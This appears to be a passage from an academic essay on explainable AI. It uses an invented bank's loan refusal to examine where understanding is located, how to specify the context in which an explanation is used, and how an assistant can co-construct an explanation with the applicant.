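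They were partly arguing against the extreme position that internal states have no effect on behaviour. Suchman's report is more moderate. In it, she accepts that individual predispositions and conventional meanings play a role, but complains that researchers have neglected the interaction between people. On that reading, the two sides disagree mainly about what to study first, and a designer can learn from both.

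Recent writing on AI mostly makes the causal claim. According to *Behavioural Sociology of Humans and Machines* (2026), people interpret explanations through their beliefs, professional routines, organisational practices and social expectations. *Organizational Practices and Socio-Technical Design of Human-Centered AI* (2026) uses two cases of people working with AI to argue that explaining an AI result is teamwork, and that it fails if the organisation gives employees no time for it. A supporter of the four-field model can accept all of this, because an employee with no time to think about an explanation will learn less from it wherever understanding is located.

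### Finding out what someone has understood

Suchman's report also contains the best argument for the evidential claim. One secretary asks another whether she will be there for the next ten minutes, and her colleague tells her to go ahead and take her break, although the question did not mention one. An observer could not tell how the colleague reached the right interpretation from the words alone, or even by also knowing that questions can serve as requests. The observer would need to know something about the office and its routines. Suchman concludes more generally that people make sense of one another with resources that are "not only cognitive, but interactional".

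Asking people to state everything they have understood does not solve the problem. Garfinkel told students to write down a short conversation on the left side of a page and, on the right, what the speakers had understood each other to be talking about. The more precision he demanded, the longer the task became, until the students protested that it was impossible. Suchman's explanation is that each attempt to spell out what the speakers had meant gave the students more to spell out, so they were not simply copying out a finished list from memory. For the loan website, an instruction like "explain the refusal as fully as you can" may therefore produce some of the understanding it is meant to measure.

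What people can observe also depends on their training. Goodwin (1994), in *Professional Vision*, argued that members of a profession pick out certain features against a background and classify them with shared coding schemes, as archaeologists do with a patch of dirt and lawyers did in court with the video of police officers beating Rodney King. He held that the object of knowledge emerges from the interplay between the material and these practices. Buschmeier and colleagues cite his later work for the example of archaeologists who must learn how to hold a colour chart next to the soil before they can describe its colour.

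The bank has its own coding scheme. Its rule refers to net monthly income, and only the bank's practice determines whether that includes tips, child benefit or irregular overtime. An applicant who includes overtime when the bank does not may apply the 20% rule flawlessly and still get the wrong result. If the bank changed its definition, someone who had understood the rule would now be mistaken about it, although nothing in that person's mind had changed.

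In this sense, understanding never lies only in the mind, because whether a person's beliefs are correct depends on the world, and some of the relevant facts are social. Individualists can accept this, since knowing the time of a train also depends on facts outside the mind. They need only add that the person's grasp of the rule is in the mind, while the facts that make it correct are outside. They can also accept the evidential claim, because something needed to detect understanding need not be part of it, just as a thermometer a doctor needs to detect a fever is not part of the fever.

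### Learning as participation

The anthropologist Jean Lave takes a stronger position. In *Situating Learning in Communities of Practice* (1991), she uses the term "cognition plus" for a common approach whose supporters assume that thinking goes on inside individuals and then study social factors as conditions that affect it. Her own theory treats learning, thinking and knowing as relations among people active in a socially structured world. Lave and Etienne Wenger argued that newcomers learn by taking part at the edge of a community's work and gradually moving towards full participation. Their *Situated Learning* (1991) states the constitutive claim in its most general form, that person, activity and world "mutually constitute each other".

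Their evidence comes from apprenticeships. Among the Yucatec Maya, a future midwife usually has a mother or grandmother in the profession and learns from daily life with her, with hardly anything an observer would call teaching. Lave contrasts this with butchers' apprentices in American supermarkets. Managers put them at the meat-wrapping machine, where they were most useful, while the skilled butchers cut meat in a separate cold room, so the apprentices officially belonged to the trade but had no access to the work they were supposed to learn.

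These cases show that access to a practice greatly affects what people learn. They do not decide between Lave's theory and "cognition plus", which explains the butchers equally well, because without practice they did not acquire the skill. A trained midwife who moved to a distant village would presumably keep most of her skill. Lave could answer that she can work there only if the villagers accept her as a midwife. Her work does depend on their acceptance, but the dispute is about whether her understanding does too.

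The apprentice butchers are more useful for the normative claim. Their managers wanted to prepare large amounts of meat efficiently, and the apprentices' ignorance was an unintended side effect. If the way an institution organises its work determines who gets to understand it, those in charge bear some responsibility for the result, even if one rejects Lave's view that exploitation in an apprenticeship is part of the learning itself. A bank that explains its decisions only to its own analysts is in a similar position.

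### Cockpits, notebooks and the extended mind

An airliner's cockpit is a better case for the constitutive claim. Before landing, pilots look up the right speeds for the plane's weight and set markers at them on the airspeed dial, so that nobody has to remember the numbers. In *How a Cockpit Remembers Its Speeds*, Hutchins analysed this as a memory task performed by the whole system of pilots and instruments. He followed the information as it passed between them, much as a psychologist might follow it through a single mind. He concluded that the cognitive properties of such a system can differ radically from those of the people in it. Testing each pilot's memory separately would therefore give a poor idea of how well the crew keeps track of its speeds.

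The general theory is called distributed cognition. Hollan, Hutchins and Kirsh set the limits of a cognitive process by how its elements work together, wherever those elements are. In their view, happening in a brain is not enough to make a process cognitive, and a process that happens between several brains can still be cognitive.

Clark and Chalmers make a philosophical argument for a similar view in *The Extended Mind*. They start with Tetris, a computer game in which players fit falling shapes into gaps. Kirsh and Maglio found that rotating a shape 90 degrees mentally takes about 1,000 milliseconds, while rotating it on the screen with a button takes about 300, including the time to select the button. Players use the button partly to find out whether a shape will fit. If a brain implant did the rotating, people would readily count it as thinking. Clark and Chalmers argue that rotation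 on the screen should also count, because only the location differs. Philosophers call this the parity principle.

Their best-known example extends the argument to beliefs. Inga wants to see an exhibition at the Museum of Modern Art, remembers that the museum is on 53rd Street, and goes there. Otto, who has Alzheimer's disease and writes down what he needs to know in a notebook he always carries, looks up the address and goes there too. Most people would say that Inga believed the museum was on 53rd Street even before she thought about it. Clark and Chalmers say the same of Otto, because his notebook does for him what memory does for Inga. They then imagine Twin Otto, whose body and brain are identical to Otto's but whose notebook gives the address as 51st Street. Twin Otto goes to 51st Street, and they conclude that his belief differs from Otto's.

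They distinguish this from an older thesis of the philosophers Hilary Putnam and Tyler Burge, that facts outside the head help determine what a thought is about. The bank's definition of income matters in roughly the way that older thesis describes. It affects whether an applicant's belief is correct, but an applicant who has never seen the definition does not use it in reasoning. Otto does use his notebook, and its contents determine where he walks.

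Clark and Chalmers set conditions for treating something external as part of a person's beliefs. The person must consult it regularly, have easy access to it and accept its information automatically. They are less sure about a fourth condition, that the person consciously accepted the information earlier. They also allow that another person could play this role, given enough trust, reliance and accessibility. Their examples include one partner in an unusually interdependent couple, and an accountant.

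A loan calculator on a bank's website does not meet these conditions. An applicant may use it for ten minutes and never see it again, and Clark and Chalmers say they would be much less likely to credit Otto with a belief if he had consulted a book only once. A sister who has handled the applicant's finances for years comes much closer to meeting them. So even if the extended mind theory is correct, it applies to few of the situations in which an AI system gives a member of the public an explanation.

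The extended mind thesis fits professionals who use a system every day better, but its requirement that they accept the system's output automatically causes a problem. Buschmeier and colleagues associate deep understanding with healthy distrust and with knowledge of a system's limits and biases. A credit officer who checks each recommendation critically does not accept it automatically, so under the thesis the recommendations do not count among the officer's own beliefs. A colleague who accepts every recommendation without thinking comes closer to having the system as part of their mind, yet seems to understand it less.

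### Adams and Aizawa's objection

Adams and Aizawa begin *Defending the Bounds of Cognition* with a joke about Clark's view, in which a pencil thinks that 2 + 2 = 4 because it is coupled to a mathematician. They accuse Clark of a "coupling-constitution fallacy", which is inferring that an object is part of a thinker's cognition because it interacts closely with the thinker. Nerve cells, for example, interact closely with the muscles they control but are not part of them.

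The objection works well against a quick argument from co-construction. Suppose an applicant would never have understood the refusal without talking to an adviser. This means the conversation was necessary, but it doesn't show whether the conversation is part of the understanding the applicant now has.

The objection works less well against the example of Otto, because Clark and Chalmers argue that his notebook does the same job as a memory, as well as that he is in close contact with it. Clark (2006) answered the joke about the pencil by pointing out that a single nerve cell does not think either, although it belongs to a system that does. The question is whether the person and the object together form such a system.

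Adams and Aizawa therefore want a criterion that distinguishes cognitive processes from others. They propose that cognition must involve "non-derived content", meaning representations whose meaning does not come from social convention. The address in Otto's notebook means something only because people have agreed on how to use words and numbers, whereas they believe Inga's memory has its meaning naturally. Clark objected that picturing overlapping circles to solve a problem is surely thinking, even though the circles' meaning in set theory is conventional. Adams and Aizawa replied that the convention explains only how people came to have such images. Similarly, nobody could have pictured a car before someone invented one, but the invention does not give the mental picture its meaning.

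Adams and Aizawa also argue from science that brains process information differently from notebooks, cameras and DVD players, and that psychologists have found laws of human memory that are unlikely to hold for paper. Clark suggested that a more abstract description, in terms of storing, transforming and retrieving information, might cover both memory and notebooks. Adams and Aizawa replied that this is merely possible, and that Clark had not produced a law covering both.

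In *Extended cognition and constitution*, the philosopher Michael Kirchhoff traces this disagreement to the fact that arguments from parity depend on how finely one describes the job in question. If the job is described coarsely, as keeping an address available for later use, Otto's notebook and Inga's memory do the same job, but many other things may then count as part of the mind, which makes it implausibly large. If the job is described finely, the notebook and the memory do different jobs. Neither side can show which level of description is correct, and Adams and Aizawa admit that psychology has no established theory of what makes a process cognitive. Until it has one, a designer would be unwise to base a decision on either answer.

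### Grasping connections, alone or in a group

Otto's notebook contains an address, and knowing an address takes very little understanding. Buschmeier and colleagues mention that some philosophers distinguish knowledge from understanding, citing Stephen Grimm for the point that a person can acquire knowledge easily and in isolated pieces, and Linda Zagzebski for the view that understanding connects the pieces in a structured whole. Buschmeier and colleagues set the distinction aside because they consider the difference marginal.

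A notebook can store a bank's lending rule and an applicant's income, but somebody has to see that a longer term can make up for a larger loan. If understanding consists in grasping such connections, it belongs to the person who grasps them, and the notebook is only a source of material. The philosopher Alison Hills describes understanding why something is so as a set of abilities, such as explaining it in one's own words and drawing the right conclusion in a similar case. An applicant who has to ask a sister for every answer lacks these abilities, however reliable the sister is. Hills's account is close to that of Speith and colleagues.

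These accounts make a good case for the individualist when there is one explainee, but they are less decisive about groups. Suppose one employee of a bank knows how the credit model works, a second knows the lending policy, and a third deals with complaints. None of them could explain a refusal alone, but together they can answer whatever a customer asks. On a strict view, a group understands only what its members understand, so the bank does not understand its own refusals. On a more generous view, the bank does understand them, because its employees combine what they know when they work together.

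Hutchins's cockpit supports the generous view, but only for memory. Markers on a dial can preserve a speed without anyone connecting it to anything else. To understand the refusal as a group, the employees would have to combine their knowledge well enough to handle new questions. If they can do this regularly, it seems pedantic to deny that the department understands its decisions. *Why We Care About Understanding* offers some support for this because it ties understanding to robust competence, which customers have reason to care about in institutions as well as individuals.

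The loan applicant is not a member of such a team. The bank's employees may together understand the refusal perfectly while the applicant does not understand it. Collective understanding is therefore a sensible target for an explanation that serves a credit department or a flight crew, but an explanation for the person affected by the decision still needs to aim for that person's own understanding.

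### Two applicants with the same grasp

A case where two people have the same knowledge but different circumstances tests the constitutive claim more directly. Suppose the invented bank offers no term longer than 24 months, and two applicants each earn 2,000 a month and need the full 12,000. As before, approval would require an income of 2,500. One applicant is a nurse who can take on extra shifts. The other is a pensioner who cannot increase their income.

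The nurse and the pensioner read the same explanation and understand it equally well. Both can state the rule and say what it ignores. Asked about a loan of 9,000 over 20 months, both work out that the instalment would be 450 and the required income 2,250. The nurse takes the extra shifts and gets the loan, while the pensioner can do nothing with the explanation.

The view that they differ in understanding has some merit. Enabledness is knowing how to do something, and the pensioner cannot do what the explanation describes. Buschmeier and colleagues also extend their concept of agency in their closing argument to include the ability to overcome disadvantages connected with group membership, and they list age among these memberships. The pensioner lacks agency in this sense. If agency is a high degree of comprehension and enabledness, as they say at one point, then the pensioner must lack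 one or the other.

But this confuses knowing how to do something with having the chance to do it. A pianist without a piano still knows how to play. If the pensioner's pension rose to 2,500 tomorrow, the pensioner could apply successfully without further explanation. But the butchers' apprentices would still have had to learn how to cut meat if they had moved from the wrapping machine to the cold room. This suggests that we can tell the two problems apart by imagining that people have the opportunity they lack and asking whether they would still need something explained. If so, they also lack understanding.

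By this test, the nurse and the pensioner differ in opportunity. Speith and colleagues' account implies the same, since their job applicant counts as able to intervene if she knows what to add to her application, even if she lacks the qualification. Agency in the extended sense then requires both deep understanding and circumstances that leave the person some room to act.

A supporter of the constitutive claim might object that the case is artificial. Real people who cannot use an explanation have little reason to study it, so the pensioner would probably not grasp the rule as well as the nurse. This is plausible, because motivation depends heavily on expected benefit. But this would be an effect of opportunity on understanding, and we can only describe such an effect if we treat the two as distinct.

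Keeping them apart also supports the normative claim better than merging them does. If the pensioner's difficulty counted as poor understanding, the bank could respond by commissioning a clearer explanation, and the pensioner would still have no loan. Once it is clear that the pensioner understands the rule, only the rule and the pensioner's circumstances are left to discuss. Whether a bank should refuse people who cannot raise their income is a question of fairness, which a clearer explanation would not resolve.

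### What follows for the loan website

A designer who believes that the two applicants differ in understanding has to regard the explanation as a failure for the pensioner. Better wording will not fix this. The bank would have to change its lending policy, for example by offering longer terms or taking savings into account, so the designer's task would grow to include that policy. A designer who believes that the applicants differ in opportunity can regard the explanation as a success and stop revising it. The danger is that this designer will also stop thinking about the pensioner, although the normative claim gives good reason to continue.

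The page should be much the same in either case. Both designers would ask applicants what they can change before suggesting anything. Offering several counterfactuals, as Wachter and colleagues recommend, makes it more likely that an applicant can use one of them, but the pensioner can use none, and the page should say so plainly. "Your income would have to be 2,500" encourages the pensioner to keep looking for a solution that does not exist. A statement that this bank will not lend the full amount under its present rule would at least let the pensioner try elsewhere or object. Both designers would also count the applicants left without a usable option and report the number to whoever sets the lending policy.

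The designer who separates understanding from opportunity records two results for each applicant: whether they grasped the rule and whether they had an option they could take. The other designer records a single result that combines the two. That result would improve whenever applicants got a pay rise, even if nobody had read the explanation. The bank could also raise its average by attracting more applicants who can work overtime. Recording two results is more informative, even for a designer who thinks the broader notion of understanding is correct.

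Designers must also decide whether applicants may use help during a test, such as a calculator or a sister. An individualist can allow this, because in the four-field model the flexible use of such resources is a sign of deeper enabledness. Applicants who will have the calculator at home should therefore have it in the test. Theories of situated cognition lead to the same advice. Buschmeier and colleagues note that in these theories knowledge is tied to the situations in which people acquire it, so unused knowledge is not a defect in the person. On this view, an applicant who does well in a laboratory and badly at home has learned how to deal with the rule in a laboratory. Under either theory, designers should test people where they will use the explanation.

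The choice between these answers matters in practice only when the explainee may lose outside help. If an applicant can find a suitable loan only with the sister's help, a supporter of the extended mind may say that the applicant understands through her, while an individualist will say that only the sister understands. This disagreement hardly matters when the two fill in an application together, but it matters a great deal if the applicant later has to dispute a refusal alone, and the designer should then test the applicant without the sister.

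## Describing the situation in which an explanation is used

The situation in which a loan applicant reads a refusal includes the applicant's purpose, the stakes, the time available, what the applicant already knows about loans and who can help. An applicant may find a suitable loan with a sister's help but fail without her, even though the page on the screen is the same. XAI researchers often recommend taking such context into account, but few explain what it includes. TRR 318 devoted its 2025 conference to the subject, on the grounds that no single explanation can meet every need.

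### Context as part of the definition

The 2026 definition by Leue and colleagues includes context in the specification, along with the information, the explanandum, a representative of the target group and the goal. They compared four earlier definitions and drew on three, of which two mention context and one mentions a goal, but none mentions both. A designer needs both, because one person may want to challenge a refusal while another, with the same page and the same free evening, may want to apply again.

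Leue and colleagues use "context" broadly to cover people, environmental conditions, time, the explainee and the explanandum, and they allow that it might include the goal. The following table uses "context" only for what the other parts leave out, so that each fact appears once and the specification is easier to check. The table applies the definition to the invented bank, which has refused to lend 12,000 over 24 months to someone who earns 2,000 a month.

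| Part of the definition | Applicant at home | Clerk with a queue |
|---|---|---|
| Explanandum | The refusal | The same refusal |
| Representative | An adult with no knowledge of banking | An employee who knows the 20% rule |
| Context | A free evening, a calculator on the page, nobody to ask, some days after the decision | About a minute, the customer at the counter, other customers waiting |
| Goal | Decide whether to apply again, and for what | Give the customer a correct answer and something to consider |
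| Information | The rule in one sentence, the income and instalment the bank used, two loans that would pass, and the calculator | Income on file 2,000; limit 400 a month; requested 500; would pass: 9,600 over 24 months or 12,000 over 30 |

The clerk's version leaves out the rule because the clerk already knows it, and the calculator because there is no time to use it. It keeps the recorded income because the clerk can ask the customer on the spot whether the figure is right.

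For AI in the home, *Finding Uncommon Ground* (2025) proposes giving each user the fact or inference for which the system has the least evidence that the user knows or accepts it. The clerk would then see the recorded income, and the applicant would see the 20% rule. But an applicant who saw only the rule could not discover that the bank had recorded the wrong income. The paper makes an exception for areas such as medicine and law, where explanations may have to be complete or the same for everyone. A loan refusal seems closer to these areas than to household AI, so the applicant's page should show the income too.

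Leue and colleagues also distinguish the context of the explanation from the context of the explanandum. In their example, Bob tries several times to order a coffee from a smart machine and gives up. Later, he learns from an app that the machine was still cleaning itself. At the bank counter, the applicant may hear the explanation seconds after the refusal, but at home the applicant may read it days later. If the applicant's income has risen to 2,500 by then, the limit is now 500 a month and the original request would pass. The applicant can notice this only if the page shows the date of the income figure.

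An explanation can also come before the event. The bank could show the limit of 400 a month while the applicant is still filling in the form, and the applicant might then not request a loan that the bank would refuse.

The requirement that an explanation be provably correct is easier to meet for the loan than for the situation in which the explanation is used. The bank can prove that 9,600 over 24 months satisfies its rule, but it can only assume that the applicant has a free evening. Leue and colleagues concede that models of context involve idealisation. A designer should therefore treat the context row of the table as a list of assumptions to check.

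### Who, what and how

In *Beyond Technocratic XAI*, Dhar, Brandl and colleagues (2025) offer practitioners three questions: who needs the explanation, what needs explaining, and how should the explanation reach them? They identify four groups who need explanations. Developers build the system, validators audit it, operators use its outputs in their work, and subjects are affected by its decisions. In banking, for example, bankers are operators who know their field well but not the technology, while customers are subjects who may know little about either.

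The "what" question covers whether to explain one decision or the whole model, and whether to describe the model's behaviour or its internal mechanism. It also covers how much model access, time and computing power a method needs. Methods like LIME often run the model hundreds of times, and the delay could use up much of the clerk's minute. Designers answer the "how" question by choosing numbers, pictures, text, interactive tools or a combination.

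Dhar and colleagues work through the example of a hospital model that estimates the risk of a patient with chronic heart failure being readmitted within 30 days. A clinician receives a high-risk alert and must respond quickly. The clinician has deep medical training but knows little about machine learning, and the hospital has little money for explanation tools. Dhar and colleagues choose SHAP, a method that divides a prediction into contributions from individual features, and suggest showing the contributions in a ranked bar chart.

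In this example, time pressure is listed under "who", as if it were a characteristic of clinicians, yet the same clinician may have half an hour for the next patient. Dhar and colleagues recognise that people in one role differ, since a senior cardiologist and an overburdened junior doctor may not have the same time or the same trust in automation. But a designer using their three questions still has no obvious place to record that one person's circumstances change during the day.

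The omission may explain an inconsistency in their advice. In one place they list interactive tools as a good fit for operators and subjects. Elsewhere they recommend these tools especially for developers, validators and skilled operators, and write that subjects often need explanations that take little mental effort. Both recommendations can be right for a loan applicant, who may enjoy an interactive calculator at home but have no use for it at the counter. Adding "when and where?" to the three questions would let the designer record this difference.

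### The situation as people interpret it

A list of circumstances does not show how people will interpret them. *Sensible AI* (Kaur, Adar and colleagues, 2022) addresses this problem with sensemaking, the organisational theorist Karl Weick's account of how people find meaning in events, especially surprising ones. Weick identified seven properties of sensemaking, and the paper derives a claim about AI explanations from each.

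Several of these claims concern the moment when someone reads an explanation. The order in which people see explanations affects what they understand. An interruption can also change what they understand, depending on which emotion it causes and how strongly. People who receive an explanation before they have time to think about a prediction will make less sense of it. Once people have a plausible explanation, they tend not to look for the accurate one. The other claims are that people accept explanations that support a positive view of themselves, that social context changes how well explanations work, and that highlighting different parts of an explanation leads to different understandings.

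This would favour having the loan website ask applicants why they think the bank refused them, and only then give the reason, although the clerk has no time for such an exercise. An applicant who guessed age or an old debt might then notice that the actual reason is different.

Kaur and colleagues illustrate the claims with scenarios adapted from press articles and research papers, and they state that other causes could explain the events. In one scenario, a police officer monitors software that predicts where crime will occur. After being praised for several arrests, the officer uses the software's explanations to justify the choice of area. The next day, the officer sees public outrage about an arrest just before writing the report, and may now mention that the predictions are sometimes wrong. This sequence of events is believable but invented, so the seven claims are best treated as hypotheses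 that can alert a designer to things worth checking.

They also use the example of a doctor who receives a predicted diagnosis with a chart of the symptoms that influenced it. The chart does not show that the patient's other symptoms are fluctuating, that the model had little training data on similar patients, or that nurses have noticed relevant symptoms in the visiting family. Kaur and colleagues conclude that better explanations will never be enough to make such systems reliable to use. This is too sweeping for the lack of training data, since a designer could add that information to the display. It is more convincing for the nurses' observation, because the system has no access to it.

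In the more recent book *Social explainable AI*, Rohlfing, Främling and colleagues (2026) treat context as something that can change during an explanation. They distinguish the situation from the context, and describe constructed context as an interpretation of the situation that develops step by step. They define social XAI as systems that let explaining adapt to the user "along with the unfolding context of interaction". In the chapter *Models of the situation, the explanandum, and the interaction partner*, Buhl, Vollmer and colleagues (2026) treat the situation and the person in separate models, whereas Leue and colleagues include the explainee in the context.

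At the bank, for example, the queue is part of the situation, but a new clerk may see it as a reason to hurry while an experienced one takes the time the customer needs. An applicant's purpose can also change within minutes. Someone who opens the page only to find out what went wrong may see that a 30-month term would pass and start planning another application. A specification written in advance can describe the starting situation, but it cannot determine the context for the whole exchange.

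### Six decisions and six explanations

Ahn, Alikhani and colleagues (2025), in *Human-centered explanation does not fit all*, tested whether people value different explanations in different situations. They recruited 839 adults in the United States through the online platform Prolific, in three rounds between January and April 2022. One round was for people aged 55 and over, who are usually under-represented on such platforms. They analysed the 698 responses that remained after removing incomplete and careless ones.

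Each participant read one randomly assigned scenario. A bank refused a loan, a driving app predicted a late arrival, a medical system gave a favourable or unfavourable diagnosis, or a film service made a good or bad recommendation. The participant then ranked six explanations of that decision:

- a complete explanation, with all the causes
- a counterfactual
- a contrast with another person who had the opposite result
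- a contrast with the participant's own past, when the result was the opposite
- a brief comparison with someone who had the same result
- a thorough comparison with someone who had the same result.

With all scenarios combined, the complete explanation came first on every criterion: sufficiency, understandability, usefulness, trust and overall preference. But for the late arrival, the contrast with the person's own past (the usual journey was on time because there was no snow) did about as well as the complete explanation, and so did the contrast with another person for the unfavourable diagnosis. For the refused loan, the counterfactual and the contrast with a successful applicant were the most popular, and the complete explanation was less popular than in the other scenarios.

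Participants who read about the loan or the unfavourable diagnosis felt more motivated to examine the information than those who read about films. Participants felt less able to make sense of the information in the medical scenarios, and felt they had less opportunity to do so in the driving scenario. These differences in motivation, ability and opportunity correspond roughly to stakes, prior knowledge and time.

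The scenarios vary in several ways at once, so it is hard to tell which of these differences changed the rankings. Ahn and colleagues suggest that counterfactuals suited the loan because the outcome was a win or a loss. But the loan scenario also differed from the others in subject and in how much people thought they knew about it. Only the two medical scenarios and the two film scenarios form pairs that share a subject and differ in the result. In their discussion, Ahn and colleagues describe contrastive explanations as less effective in time-sensitive situations and for win-or-lose outcomes, which contradicts their results for the driving app and the loan.

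Participants' written comments suggest another reason for the loan rankings. Some preferred explanations that mentioned a factor they already considered decisive. In the loan scenario, 17 comments referred to employment and 17 to income, and one participant wrote that "income matters". An explanation may therefore be popular because it confirms people's expectations, which is a poor reason to prefer it if those expectations are wrong.

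All these results come from rankings and self-reports. No participant had been refused a loan or had to find one that the bank would approve. Ahn and colleagues acknowledge that people's sense of understanding may not match their actual understanding. This matters for the complete explanation, which participants rated highest for helping them understand the decision but poorly for ease of picking out the important information. A test of what they could do with it might have supported either rating. The study gives designers of loan websites a reason to put a counterfactual near the top of the page, where applicants will probably welcome it, but it does not show that applicants will understand the refusal better.

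Two studies add evidence about urgency. *Does tone matter* (2026) varied the situation but kept to one subject, route recommendations for public transport. In urgent situations, the 150 participants in its online experiment welcomed humorous and empathetic tones less than neutral or authoritative ones. *Tell Me Why, When, and How* (2026) examined how older adults perceive a conversational assistant's explanations. The context changed the effect of an explanation's information source on six of seven measures. In an emergency, for example, live sensor data can show a person why the assistant has raised an alarm. Both studies concern preferences and perceptions, but *Does tone matter* provides stronger evidence that the situation itself has an effect, because the subject stayed the same.

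### Knowing when to stop

A designer could describe the situation in which an applicant reads an explanation indefinitely. The applicant may have slept badly, distrust banks, or be on a train with a weak connection. Each detail may require another, as Garfinkel's students found when they tried to write out what a conversation had meant. If context has no limit, a requirement to describe it seems impossible to meet.

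*Explanation Beyond Intuition* (2025) limits the context of an explanation, by definition, to its audience, language and purpose. This definition does not settle how much detail the designer should include under each heading. For example, two clerks may belong to the same audience, use the same language and want to answer the customer, even if only one of them has a queue. The designer could account for the queue by changing the purpose to "answer the customer within a minute", but could add any other circumstance in the same way.

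A more helpful rule is to record a feature of the situation only if changing it would change the explanation the person needs or the result of giving it. By this rule, the designer should record whether the clerk has a queue, because a clerk with ten free minutes could open the calculator and work out a mixed option with the customer, such as 10,800 over 27 months. The designer need not record the queue's exact length, because the clerk will be in a hurry whether four people are waiting or five.

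The rule makes the task finite because a bank can provide only a limited number of explanations. If the website has four versions of the page, the designer has to sort situations into at most four groups. Two yes-or-no questions might be enough, such as whether the reader works for the bank and whether the reader has time to explore. Noise in the branch may affect the result without requiring a different text. The designer should then record the noise in the test plan, because it could explain why the same page works less well in the branch.

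The rule needs a threshold because almost any circumstance could change the result a little. For example, if Kaur and colleagues are right about emotion, an upset applicant will take in different things from a calm one. The designer can base the threshold on the target for the explanation, which in the earlier example is that the applicant should be able to find two changes to the application that would bring approval. If upset applicants can still do this, the designer can ignore their mood. If many of them cannot, a shorter page or the chance to return to it later might help.

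Checking one feature at a time can also mislead. Suppose an applicant has a calculator on the page and an adviser in the room. If either one is missing, the applicant can use the other and get the same result, so a designer who considered them separately would record neither. But if both are missing, the applicant may never find the mixed option. Designers should therefore also consider what happens when features that can replace one another are missing together.

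A more serious difficulty is that the designer must know a feature's effect to decide whether to record it, and before anyone has used the page, this knowledge is partly guesswork. Främling, Wrede and Thommes (2026), in *Exploration of Explaining Content*, a chapter of *Social explainable AI*, argue that XAI systems need to deal with contextual factors beyond their predefined scope. Using the rule, a designer can stop for now with a list short enough to test, but may add to it after people have used the page.

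### Noticing what the description left out

An explanation with the wrong target is likely to cause problems wherever people use it, while one whose designer has overlooked part of the context will tend to work in some situations and fail in others. An average can hide the difference between situations. Suppose 80 of 100 applicants who read the page on a computer find two acceptable changes, but only 40 of 100 who read it on a phone do. Seeing only the overall success rate of 60%, the designer might rewrite the text, when the problem may be that the calculator does not fit on a small screen. Phone users may also have less time or less experience with loans, so before redesigning the page the designer should assign applicants to phones and computers at random and compare the results.

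People's behaviour around an explanation provides other clues. If clerks copy the two suggested loans onto paper, customers probably need something to take home. If applicants keep asking whether "income" includes overtime, the designer has overestimated what they already know. If they follow a suggestion exactly and are refused again, their circumstances may have changed since the bank calculated it, or the page may have left out a condition.

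Kaur and colleagues describe a medical case in which much of the missing context lay outside the system. Developers had trained a model to detect diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, mainly on photographs taken in the United States. It ran into unexpected problems in Thailand, where many clinics had no dedicated room for taking the photographs, so their quality varied. Patients were also used to waiting four or five weeks for a result, so they might not have set aside time to travel to a specialist in a larger city on the day of the test. Even a perfect explanation of the model's prediction would not have solved this problem, but telling patients in advance that they might be referred the same day could have helped.

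Some failures can't be detected from the bank's records, where an applicant who loses the internet connection on a train and gives up looks the same as one who understood the refusal and decided not to borrow. The bank could ask people later why they did not apply again, but the answer would come too late to change the explanation they received.

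## Designing the explanation as an exchange

The practical argument for designing an explanation as an exchange is that the explainer can learn about a problem in time to help. For example, a bank might help an applicant by asking about difficulties while the applicant is still reading, rather than learning months later why they gave up. TRR 318 has built much of its work on a 2021 framework for such exchanges. The framework's central idea is co-construction, in which the explainer and explainee each respond to what the other has just said or done.

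The framework identifies three shortcomings in earlier XAI. Developers often treated an explanation as complete once it accurately described the system's internals, as if anyone who received the information would understand it and know what to do next. Those who did consider the recipient usually tried to personalise the explanation in advance, based on characteristics such as expertise or motivation. But understanding changes during an explanation, so a profile that was accurate at the start may soon be wrong.

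People often discover what they need to understand only by talking about it, but developers also assumed that they could identify what needed explaining before any conversation took place. In the framework's example, a program advises a job seeker to acquire an unusual combination of qualifications. The job seeker may want the reasons so they can question the advice, or may accept it and want to know how to proceed. After learning something about the recommended field, they may have a different question.

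A designer still needs to start with a target, because without one the explainer could not tell whether the applicant was making progress. In co-construction, the explainer can revise that target during the exchange.

### Monitoring and scaffolding

Monitoring means checking what the explainee understands, for instance by asking a question or noticing a puzzled reply. Scaffolding means adjusting the help to that understanding. The term comes from research on how adults help children with tasks slightly beyond them. The adult does the parts the child cannot yet do and withdraws the help as the child improves.

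Some evidence suggests that monitoring matters when people work together. The psychologists Herbert Clark and Meredyth Krych found that pairs who could not monitor each other made eight times as many errors as pairs who could. However, they were not studying explanations, and the framework's researchers accept that such findings still need to be checked in explanatory dialogues.

The framework describes the loop in symbols, which a slightly simpler notation can convey. At time t, the explainee has some conception of the explanandum, C(t). The explainer cannot observe it and has to infer an estimate, M(t), from what the explainee says and does. The explainer also has a goal, G(t), which is what the explainee should come to understand. The explainer then acts on the difference

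Δ(G(t), M(t))

The explainer should give more help when the difference is large and can stop when it is close to zero. The conception, estimate and goal all depend on t because each can change from one turn to the next.

The formula compares the goal with the explainer's estimate of C(t), since the explainer has no access to C(t) directly. If the estimate is wrong, the help will be wrong too, even when the explainer responds to the estimate perfectly. The framework lists the parts an adaptive explainer needs but leaves open which signals to use for the estimate, how to calculate the difference and how to choose the next step.

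The framework describes understanding as something the partners construct together, but C(t) belongs only to the explainee. A supporter of the cognitive model could therefore adopt the whole loop without abandoning any part of that model.

### One exchange about the refused loan

Suppose the invented bank replaces its refusal page with an assistant. As before, the applicant earns 2,000 a month and has asked to borrow 12,000 over 24 months, and the bank accepts instalments of up to 20% of income. The assistant's initial goal is to enable the applicant to find two changes that would get the loan approved.

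The assistant first asks what the applicant wants to know. The applicant asks why the bank refused someone who has never missed a payment. The assistant can infer from this question that the applicant thinks payment history determined the bank's decision, a belief that no profile would have contained.

The assistant replies that payment history played no part. The instalment would have been 500, and the limit at this income is 400. It could now list loans that would be approved, but it first asks whether a longer term would make approval more or less likely. The applicant says less likely, because the bank would have to wait longer to be repaid. This is a sensible guess about banks in general, but it is wrong about this one. An applicant who had only read the figures would still believe it.

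Repeating the rule would probably not help, so the assistant sets a smaller problem and asks what the instalment would be if the applicant repaid the same loan over 30 months. The applicant divides 12,000 by 30 and notices that the result, 400, would just pass.

However, the applicant does not want to be in debt for 30 months. The goal should then shift from finding any two changes to finding one that the applicant can accept. The assistant mentions that the loan and the term can change together, and suggests trying 27 months. The applicant multiplies 27 by 400 and gets a loan of 10,800.

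Finally, the assistant checks whether the applicant can apply the rule to a new case without help. It asks how much the bank would lend over 25 months if the applicant's income fell to 1,800. The correct answer is 9,000, because the limit would then be 360 a month. If the applicant gets this right, the assistant should stop there. An answer of 10,000 means the applicant has kept the old limit of 400, which identifies the step to go back to.

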